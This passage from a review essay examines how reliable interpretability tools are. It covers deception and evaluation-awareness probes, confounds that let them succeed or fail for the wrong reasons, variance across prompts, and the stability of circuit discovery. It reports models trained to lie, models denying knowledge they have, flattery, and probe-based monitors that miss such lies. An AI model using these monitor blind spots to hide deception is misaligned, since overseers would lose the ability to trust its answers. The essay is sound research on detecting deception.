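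They also built probes by the method of Nguyen and colleagues and tested them on the crossed prompts. In ten models from Google's Gemma family, the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, averaging 0.70 across models, compared with 0.73 on the older, confounded test prompts. This suggests that probes built from matched yes/no pairs may depend on layout much less than Devbunova's standard probe does. The evidence is weak, though, because picking the best of 25 or more layers on the test data inflates the score. Averaged over all layers, the probes scored between 0.46 and 0.60.

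Nayan and colleagues make a stronger claim for a different probe. They trained a logistic regression on the older test prompts and applied it to rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The model's own accuracy fell from 58% to as low as 34% on the rewrites, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They concluded that the model has an internal representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. However, the rewrites add the same text to every prompt, such as a notice that the assistant is undergoing testing or a request to answer in a certain data format. Multiple-choice questions and user requests keep their original form. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but prompt format is still confounded with evaluation.

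Nayan and colleagues found an SAE feature in a small Gemma model that seems to respond to the wording of formal statements. Its average activation was 12.3 on genuine benchmark questions, at most 1.7 on the rewritten user requests, and only 0.04 on the MuTual lines. This bears on the repaired probe because a cue like this separates genuine benchmark questions from DeepSeek's imitations but has nothing to do with conversational tests. Nayan and colleagues did not look for the same cue in Llama, where Devbunova trained the repaired probe.

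### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Probes for truth can have the same flaw even when all the prompts share a layout. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), language models play a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, and the mapping from letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by tracking a particular letter.

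In ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In rival trials the two always differ, so ally and rival trials together cover all four combinations of true bit and expected answer.

On rival trials, the expected answer is the opposite of the true bit. If a probe ranks a trial with a true bit of 1 above a trial with a true bit of 0, it ranks the pair correctly for the truth and wrongly for the expected answer. If it ranks them the other way round, the reverse holds. The two AUROCs therefore always add up to one, so a truth probe that scores 0.01 on rival trials scores 0.99 as a probe for the expected answer.

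Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

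Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same system prompt, one trained on ally trials with that prompt and one carried over from a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A probe doesn't necessarily follow the expected answer just because the truth and the expected answer have the same labels in its training data. In two reward-trained models that always gave rivals the same value, truth probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969.

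The mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally set, so the extra examples could explain part of the improvement. The bit also appears in the prompt, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. This makes copying a less likely explanation, although the models did not lie reliably in that version. Jayabahu also stresses that finding the bit in the activations does not show that the model uses it.

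### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting lies. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models, half of them from a normal assistant and half from the same models playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each question had a clear yes-or-no answer that the assistant got right and the character got wrong.

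Most of the older probes did well when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that setup every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. They also wrote a compliance test in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. For example, if the model is told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

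| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
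| Simple facts, some with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe's results barely changed when both answers shared a prompt, but it ranked almost every correct answer in the compliance test below the incorrect one. It apparently learned something closer to "follows instructions" than to "is true". Von Klinski and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one, and in the other, the character privately believed the false answer. Every older probe failed at least one of the three tests.

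The last row shows their own probe. They trained it on true and false statements about simple facts, and on questions for which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For those questions, the true answer violates the instruction and is unlikely, which breaks the usual link between truth and compliance. The perfect score on the compliance test is expected because they designed the training data for it, as they acknowledge. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because the training data contained no such role-play.

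The repair may still be incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. The researchers think there are probably other confounds they have not found.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the definition of a lie, although no reasonable definition makes "[11]" more truthful than "(13)". Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, because a false statement can mislead users whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone who thinks an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying might instead consider a probe correct when it follows the character's beliefs. People also disagree about whether deception is a single concept.

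### Transfer between datasets with the same confound

Researchers often address worries about confounds by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) shows that success on this test can establish very little. Nyoma trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on lies about one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers about the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six pairings of training and test subjects.

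However, every prompt for a lie invited the model to play a fiction game, and every prompt for an honest answer was a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned this difference rather than anything specific to deception. The difference remains when the subject changes from geography to history, so the probe's transfer between them rules out only shortcuts that depend on the subject. Testing more subjects with the same prompts would not show whether the probe detects deception or the style of the prompt.

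Nyoma also trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC fell to 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. These scores are still good, which is evidence against the idea that the probe recognises only one fixed template. But both games' lying prompts describe the exchange as a game, so the probe may be responding to that. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lies, transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero, while transfer between Qwen and a third model held up. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the padding, so this control does not settle whether length was the cause.

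Crossing concept with format would address the problem more directly. Both the fiction game and the direct questions could include some trials that call for a true answer and others that call for a false one. Jayabahu notes that work on truth probes in 2024 had already shown the benefit of this approach. A direction learned only from affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" mixed truth with whether the statement was affirmative or negative, and adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

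### Whether the concept is there anyway

Defenders of probes can reply that these failures show only a poor choice of training data, and that the model may represent deception well even if a particular probe misses it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports this view. Its deception probes scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 when applied to three new datasets. Probes trained on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even when restricted to 100 directions in the activations. The paper concludes that the activations contained the information, but that training on the original data had produced a direction that did not generalise.

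The reply is right that a failed probe is not evidence of a missing concept, and Jayabahu's 1.000 on rival trials is a clear example. But a good score from a probe trained on the target data doesn't prove the concept is present either, because each dataset may contain its own shortcuts. The 0.95 could have the same explanation as the 100% that Devbunova's repaired probe achieved on MuTual. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues supports the reply better, because it did well on role-play absent from its training data.

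The reply also changes the claim from "this probe detects deception" to "the model represents deception somewhere". The second claim may be true even if the first is false, and a company that uses the probe as a monitor relies on the first. To repair the monitor, the company needs examples in the missing cells. Jayabahu points out that getting them may be impossible for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving, since no labelled examples of its deception exist.

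However, one of the two missing cells is usually easy to fill. A team can write honest answers to prompts that resemble its deception examples and check how often the probe raises a false alarm. Devbunova ran a similar test by turning ordinary requests into benchmark questions. The standard evaluation-awareness probe had a 94.5% false positive rate, which was enough by itself to show that the probe was flawed. A low false positive rate for a deception probe would not show that it can detect deception in a form absent from its training data.

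## How far a probe's score depends on which prompts were chosen

Two teams building a deception probe for the same language model will write different prompts. Their probes may get quite different scores even if neither set of prompts has an obvious flaw, such as a layout that gives the answer away. A published score reflects one team's choices, so we would like to know how much it would have changed if the team had made other equally reasonable choices.

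### Splitting up the variance of a score

A student's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on the student. Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on constructs, published a method for dealing with this, called generalizability theory, with several colleagues in 1972. In this theory, a facet is any condition of testing that could have been different, such as the topic or the marker. The theory estimates how much each facet contributes, whereas older test theory puts everything except ability into one error term.

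Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented writing test. Every person answers every essay prompt and every rater marks every essay, which lets the tester estimate these variances:

| Source of variation | One mark | Average over 3 prompts and 2 raters |
|---|---|---|
| People differ in writing ability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Some prompts are harder | 0.06 | 0.02 |
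| Some raters are stricter | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| People rank differently on different prompts | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| People rank differently with different raters | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Some raters are stricter on some prompts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

To get the last column, the tester divides a variance by 3 if it involves prompts, by 2 if it involves raters, and by 6 if it involves both, as "everything else" does. If the test only has to rank people, errors that shift everyone's score equally don't matter, so the error variance is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that reflects real differences between people, is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Doubling the number of raters would raise it to 0.78, and doubling the number of prompts would raise it to 0.82, because a person's rank depends more on the prompt than on the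 rater.

The imbalance can be much larger. In the data Brennan analyses in *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, the variance from people ranking differently on different tasks was 0.493, more than the 0.298 from differences between people. Raters contributed almost nothing. Ten tasks with one rater gave a coefficient of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters gave 0.73 despite needing 15 marks per person instead of 10.

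*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies the method to AI evaluation, with language models in place of people and the wording of the prompt as one of the facets. It notes that adding questions will not help if most of the error comes from disagreement between the judges. For a deception probe, the facets include the training prompts, the layer and the set of test cases. Working on a facet that contributes little error will leave the uncertainty in the probe's score about the same.

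### Treating prompts as a sample

Dividing by the number of prompts makes sense only if the prompts are a sample from a larger set that the tester cares about. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert H. Clark accused language researchers of a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". They treated the people in an experiment as a sample and the words as fixed, as if no other words mattered, but then drew conclusions about words in general.

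Treating responses to the same scenario as independent makes a probe's score look more precise than it is. Suppose a deception probe is tested on five scenarios with 200 responses each and classifies 80% of the responses correctly. If all 1,000 responses are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.013. But if accuracy varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for estimating accuracy on scenarios of this kind is about 0.15/√5 = 0.067, five times as large. Collecting another thousand responses from the same five scenarios would barely reduce it.

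In simulated experiments, Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*) found that tests that allowed for only one source of variation produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Brain-imaging research has had the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would object to comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely do this with the pictures or words they show participants.

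Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to tasks and research sites. A verbal hypothesis and its statistical test should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and Yarkoni argues that in most of psychology they do not. The claim "this probe detects deception" has the same mismatch if its standard error is computed from five scenarios, because the claim is about deception in general.

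Careful matching removes part of the problem. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999) points out that differences between items largely cancel if the experimenter matches or counterbalances them well. A team gets this benefit by writing an honest and a deceptive version of every scenario. But matching doesn't help if the difference between the two versions varies across scenarios, which is the variation the 0.15 above represents.

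Even the larger standard error understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the team had drawn its scenarios at random, but people tend to write the ones that come to mind easily.

### Two thousand deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) study these choices on an unusually large scale in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They build each probe from pairs of system prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception, and insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after both. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. They ignore the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe works mostly on activations from before the point where the statement becomes true or false.

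They trained 2,000 such probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of training facts (twelve sets), the tokens they averaged over (five rules) and the layer (20, 25 or 31). They scored every probe on the same validation data and used an analysis of variance to attribute the differences in score. They then repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B. The study reports shares of variance, so the last column here assumes, for illustration, that the 2,000 scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 in AUROC:

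| What varied | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama | Spread in AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% | 0.084 |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.016 |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.016 |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.008 |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% | 0.049 |

Each spread is the total standard deviation times the square root of the share, so for system prompts it is 0.10 × √0.706 = 0.084. If two teams each picked one pair of system prompts at random and did everything else the same way, their probe scores would differ by roughly 0.1 on average, which readers comparing their papers could easily mistake for progress.

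If a team instead trained ten probes, each with a randomly chosen pair of prompts, and averaged their scores, the spread in the average due to prompts would fall to 0.084/√10 = 0.027. The average measures how well the method works with a typical pair, so it is the right figure for a claim such as "probes of this kind detect deception". But a company that installs one of the ten probes still gets that probe's own performance, which may be well above or below the average.

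Natarajan and colleagues think system prompts matter most because the probes pick up an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about. But the design would favour system prompts anyway, because both classes contain the same facts and only the system prompt differs between them. Changing the facts therefore changes both classes alike. A probe that had learned some accidental difference between the two prompts, like the probes in the previous section that responded to a template, would also depend heavily on which prompts were chosen.

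### What the variance study does not estimate

The 70.6% concerns the prompts used in training, not how much a score depends on the test cases. The validation data held 50 responses, half of them deceptive, from each of three datasets. With 25 responses in each class, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. Much of this error affects all the probes together, because an unusually easy response is easy for most of them. An error that shifts every score equally cancels out in the differences between probes, so it is missing from all five rows of the table.

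The analysis also leaves out the interaction between training prompts and test datasets, which corresponds to people ranking differently on different essay prompts. A pair of system prompts might produce a probe that is excellent on insider trading and useless on flattery. Natarajan and colleagues' later results suggest that this interaction is large, but measuring it would require treating the dataset as a facet, with enough datasets to count as a sample.

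Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly all the training prompts, 23 pairs in response to one request and 34 in response to another. If thirty different researchers had written them, the share of the spread due to prompts might have been 50% or 85%. Seven of the 23 pairs are controls about things like joking and role-play. If any of the 2,000 probes were trained on the controls, poor scores from those probes would widen the spread and raise the share due to prompts.

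The small share for layers has a similar limit, since the study compared only three of them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a Mistral model at one fifth and two thirds of its depth. On one test set, where the model gives wrong answers to questions posed in a harmful context, a logistic regression scored 0.64 at the shallower layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. The choice of layer can therefore matter a lot for one kind of lie, even if it matters little on average across three others.

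### Picking the winner afterwards

If scores vary this much with the system prompts, the obvious response is to try many pairs and keep the best. How much of the improvement is real depends on when the choice happens. Natarajan and colleagues report three averages over ten test datasets:

- The baseline, with a pair of prompts from earlier work, scored 0.689.
- The single probe that did best on the validation data scored 0.721.
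- The best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results on that dataset, scored 0.797.

They call the last of these an oracle because a team could choose those probes in advance only if it already knew the answers. They based the choice behind the 0.721 on responses they never used again, so that figure doesn't have this problem.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose 23 probes are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be about 1.9σ above their common mean. If σ is 0.03, the top-scoring probe will look about 0.058 better than it is. Repeating this on ten datasets doesn't cancel the bias, because the error in the highest score is nearly always positive.

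We don't know σ for the real probes. The smallest dataset has only 54 responses, which makes each score on it uncertain by about 0.06, but probes scored on the same responses share part of that error. To test whether some probes are really better than others, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, picked the best deception-specific probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. It came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real, though agreement was much weaker on some datasets. They report the winners' ranks on the second half but not their scores, which would have been the fair comparison with 0.689.

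Almost a third of the oracle's gain comes from one dataset, where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. The baseline scored 0.374 there and the best probe scored 0.697. Reversing the baseline's scores would give 0.626, so most of this gain could come from getting the sign right.

A fairer test is to specify the kind of deception first. The researchers generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds, such as evasion, bluff and hoax, and tested the probe they had built for that kind. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of the 16 cases and was among the top three of the 16 probes in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. That supports matching probes to kinds of deception, though less strongly than the oracle suggests. In several of the new datasets many probes did well, and the deceptive replies came from prompts that requested deception, so a probe might again have been detecting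 the request rather than the deception.

A team that tests one probe on eight datasets and reports only the four with the best scores is also selecting its results. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists selecting items from a larger pool among the flexible decisions that can produce false positives in psychology.

### Whether deception is one construct

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is "inherently heterogeneous" and that nobody should expect one probe to detect all of it. If they are right, a single "deception score" covers several different things. But a probe may also fail because its training examples were too similar, even if the model has a general concept of deception.

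In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. They added a set of flattering lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user, and a set in which a prompt asks for dishonesty, so that a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for any of the five types also worked well on the other four, but mostly failed on the two added sets. A probe trained on the set with dishonesty prompts scored only about 0.28 on the five types.

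Much of that 0.28 follows from the labels, so it is weaker evidence for several concepts than it looks. In the reversed set, true statements are labelled "lie", so a probe can learn to separate true from false statements with the labels swapped, as in the game with allies and rivals. Scored for literal truth, the probe gets 0.72, so it had learned a good deal about which statements are true.

The failure on flattery is harder to explain away. Probes trained on four of the types reached 0.62 on it in the chat model and 0.74 in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Ying and colleagues suggest that assistant training moves the model's representation of flattery away from those of other falsehoods, so the number of concepts may differ between two versions of one model. Some of the flattering answers may also not be lies. The user in these prompts claims expertise, such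 as a doctorate in mathematics, and then states an answer, and a model that switches to that answer may now treat it as correct.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one. Some direction in the activations therefore separates true from false across all of them, even though probes trained on single domains did not find it. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked in one domain and were nearly useless elsewhere. They conclude that there are both general and domain-specific truth directions. But they acknowledge that the joint probe may have combined several separate cues, since it had seen examples from every domain.

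*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that was not run on the joint probe. It used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses by four language models. The collection has seven datasets, and ordinary probes fail on most of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others. A probe trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on a dataset outside its training data, or 0.915 with one difficult dataset left out.

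In the difficult dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it knows. On the Mistral model's version, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.14 and 0.13 at the two depths, while a probe trained on half of that version scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. The high scores call for caution because, on Llama's version, a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without looking inside the model. The rule works because nearly all the lies are denials and few of the honest answers are. When Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions in the activations, one in forty scored above 0.926.

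They therefore compared lies and honest replies that used exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." On these, directions built from deceptive role-play did no better than the best random directions. A direction built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral. It only just succeeded on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. So lies about a model's own knowledge may well need a different detector, at least in some models. However, the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics.

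### What would decide between one concept and several

The two readings make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run now:

| Experiment | If there are several concepts | If there is one, badly sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Train on many kinds of lie and test on a kind left out | The score stays low however many kinds go in | The score rises as kinds are added |
| Build several probes for each kind from differently worded prompts | Probes for one kind agree with each other much more than with probes for other kinds | Probes for one kind disagree about as much as probes for different kinds |
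| Change the activations along one shared direction | Only some kinds of lie change | All kinds change |

In the first experiment, the rise from 0.732 to 0.850 supports bad sampling as the explanation for most of Liars' Bench, though probably not for lies about knowledge. The pooled probe also had more training data, which may account for part of the rise. Pooling does not always help. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from 150 role-play questions in ten families, and it scored 0.881, below the 0.911 of the best single family. Unless they chose that family before seeing the scores, the comparison favours it for the reason given above.

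Natarajan and colleagues wrote only one pair of system prompts for each of their 16 kinds of deception, so the difference between the "hoax" probe and the "evasion" probe could come from the kind of deception or from the wording of the prompts. The probes do fall into groups. Scores from six of them, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlate at 0.85 on average, which suggests that those six are not separate concepts. For the other ten, it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from wording. Testing ten differently worded pairs for each kind would take 160 probes, less than a tenth of the number they trained for the variance study. A variance analysis could then compare how much scores vary between kinds with how much they vary between wordings of the same kind, ideally on several test datasets per kind.

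Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along their truth directions as it answered factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while the general direction made them less likely. This hints that the model uses the specific directions and not the general one. But the effects were small, and factual questions suit directions learned from factual statements, so it would be worth repeating the test on prompts that elicit flattery, bluffing and denial.

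The answer affects what a company has to build. If deception is one concept that the training data sampled badly, a single probe trained on more varied data should be enough. If it is 16 concepts, the company may need 16 probes, and their false alarms add up. If each probe independently flagged 1% of honest replies, together they would flag about 15%.

*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that we can generalise only from a theory of what different situations have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings does not supply one. This objection to relying on sampling is somewhat persuasive for deception, since the most worrying lies may be ones that nobody can sample yet. One theory might be that every lie requires the model to retrieve what it believes and then suppress it. Researchers could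 look for that process directly, but they would still need a varied set of lies to test the theory.

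## Whether a circuit belongs to a task or to a template

To find the process behind a lie, or any other behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, the set of connections in the network that produces it. They usually name the circuit after a task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. But they find it using sentences from a small set of templates, and the network may use other connections for other wordings of the task. If it does, the circuit belongs to the templates, and researchers who name it after the task claim more than they have tested.

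### How researchers find and score a circuit

"The book on the table" takes a singular verb, and "The books on the table" takes a plural one. Let M be the probability that the network gives to singular verbs minus the probability that it gives to plural ones. Researchers treat the first prompt as clean and the second as corrupted, then swap activations between the two runs, as in the earlier example of the lock and the gift. Here they use this method, called activation patching, on one connection at a time, and the connections whose swap lowers M the most form the circuit.

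To check the circuit, they hold everything outside it at the corrupted values and let only the circuit respond to the clean prompt. Faithfulness, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define it, is the change in output that the circuit produces divided by the change that the full network produces:

faithfulness = (M with only the circuit responding − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

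Suppose M is −0.30 on the corrupted prompt, 0.50 on the clean one, and 0.42 when only the circuit responds. Faithfulness is then 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. A score of 0 means the circuit reproduces none of the change. A score above 1 means it changes the output more than the full network does, so 1.3 is as poor a match as 0.7.

### Fifteen templates about Mary and John

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification, the task from the MIB benchmark in which John gives an apple to someone and the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads that work in parallel, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and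 a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, each with the names in either order. They filled the slots from 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. To knock out a head, they replaced its activation with an average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. Each position had to hold the same kind of word in all those sentences, so they used only single-token words and computed a separate average for each template.

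An average over sentences from one template keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including their grammar. A head that detects sentence structure can therefore be left out of the circuit, and the circuit will still receive that head's usual output. The 87% measures how well the circuit picks the name when the average for the right template replaces everything outside the circuit.

The standard method needs a matched partner, a one-token answer and an obvious wrong alternative, so it can't easily handle a user's message in which no single word decides the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives much the same reasons for choosing this task, and reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count a success whenever "Mary" is more likely than "John", even if a third word is more likely than both. That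 probably explains most of the difference.

They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network. Removing heads at random or by type affected both about equally. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 87% of the original effect. So the circuit does not fully explain the model's behavior, even on its own templates.

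### Drawing the sample again

Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variance in circuit discovery. The circuit can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates (resampling variance) or reword the prompts (rephrasing variance), and a fixed circuit can score very differently on different prompts (sample-wise variance). They compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

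Some of the variance comes from shortcuts in the calculation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and patching each one separately is slow, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an activation. A leading method, EAP-IG, moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the activation's total change.

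Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and running EAP-IG on each. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 over three tasks and three language models. For indirect object identification, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but only 0.39 and 0.34 in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits in both Llama models also gave a different answer from the full network on about two thirds of prompts. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten connections, so gaining or losing one changes the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

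Wu and colleagues reduced this variance with a method called CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, so it scores the connection 1 × (0 + 2)/2 = 1. CEAP gives the correct score of 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0, because the output did not respond while the activation was changing. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Resampling variance therefore comes partly from the tools, and better tools and more prompts can reduce it.

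### Extreme scores on single prompts

The large variation in faithfulness between individual prompts matters less than it seems to. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues trace such scores mostly to the denominator, which is the full network's change in output. If a circuit overshoots that change by 0.05 and the change is 0.8, faithfulness is 1.06. If the change is only 0.002, the same overshoot gives a faithfulness of 26. In their data, the full network's output tended to change very little on the prompts with the worst scores, and the actual gap between circuit and network tended to be small on those prompts.

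They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a tiny effect count for little. This removes the extreme scores, but it can also hide a template on which the circuit fails. Suppose a circuit recovers the whole change of 0.8 on each of 900 prompts from one template, and none of the change of 0.2 on each of 100 prompts from another. The pooled faithfulness is 720 / 740 = 0.97, although the circuit fails on a tenth of the prompts. A separate pooled score for each template would avoid both problems.

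### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

Rephrasing variance is the kind that matters for naming a circuit. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts drawn from different templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. A single subject-verb agreement circuit averaged over all the templates would therefore mix two quite different sets of connections.

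Part of the difference may come from the position of the noun the verb must agree with. In templates such as "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so its number is already present at the position where the network predicts the next word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun is the second word, and only attention can carry its number forward to the last position. If this explains the two groups, the circuits differ because the prompts pose different problems, and a linguist could have predicted the split.

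The circuits for those two prompts had 754 and 712 connections and shared 164 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 17. On the "teachers" prompt, the preference for the right verb was 0.120 in the full network but −0.224 when only the circuit from the "senators" prompt was left intact. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit from one prompt can push the output for another in the wrong direction. But a circuit that carried no information would leave the network at its corrupted output, which normally favours the wrong verb. The −0.224 may therefore only mean that the circuit did nothing, and ruling this out would require the corrupted score for that prompt. The circuit from the "teachers" prompt still gave the right preference on the "senators" prompt, at 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full network.

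They also found template-dependent circuits in other tasks and in Pythia-160M, a small model built for research. The evidence for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is weaker, because even circuits with 6,000 connections, nearly a fifth of the network, did not reach the faithfulness they required elsewhere.

They then used small models of computer code to test whether training a network with very few nonzero weights would force it to use one circuit for all templates of a task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. It did not clearly do so. Cutting the nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average overlap between templates from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks, and from 0.36 to 0.45 for a task about "else" and "elif". But overlap between different tasks rose about as much as overlap between quotation-mark templates, so the sparser networks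 may have been using the same few components for more tasks. An ordinary dense model that predicted text about as well as one of the sparse models had an overlap of 0.37 on quotation marks, compared with 0.31 for the sparse model.

Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. That goes further than their results, because many templates could share a circuit, and their own agreement templates formed only two groups. If new templates kept falling into the same few groups, researchers could describe nearly the whole task by describing each group. They could test this by adding templates and counting how often a new group appears.

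### The same heads with more connections

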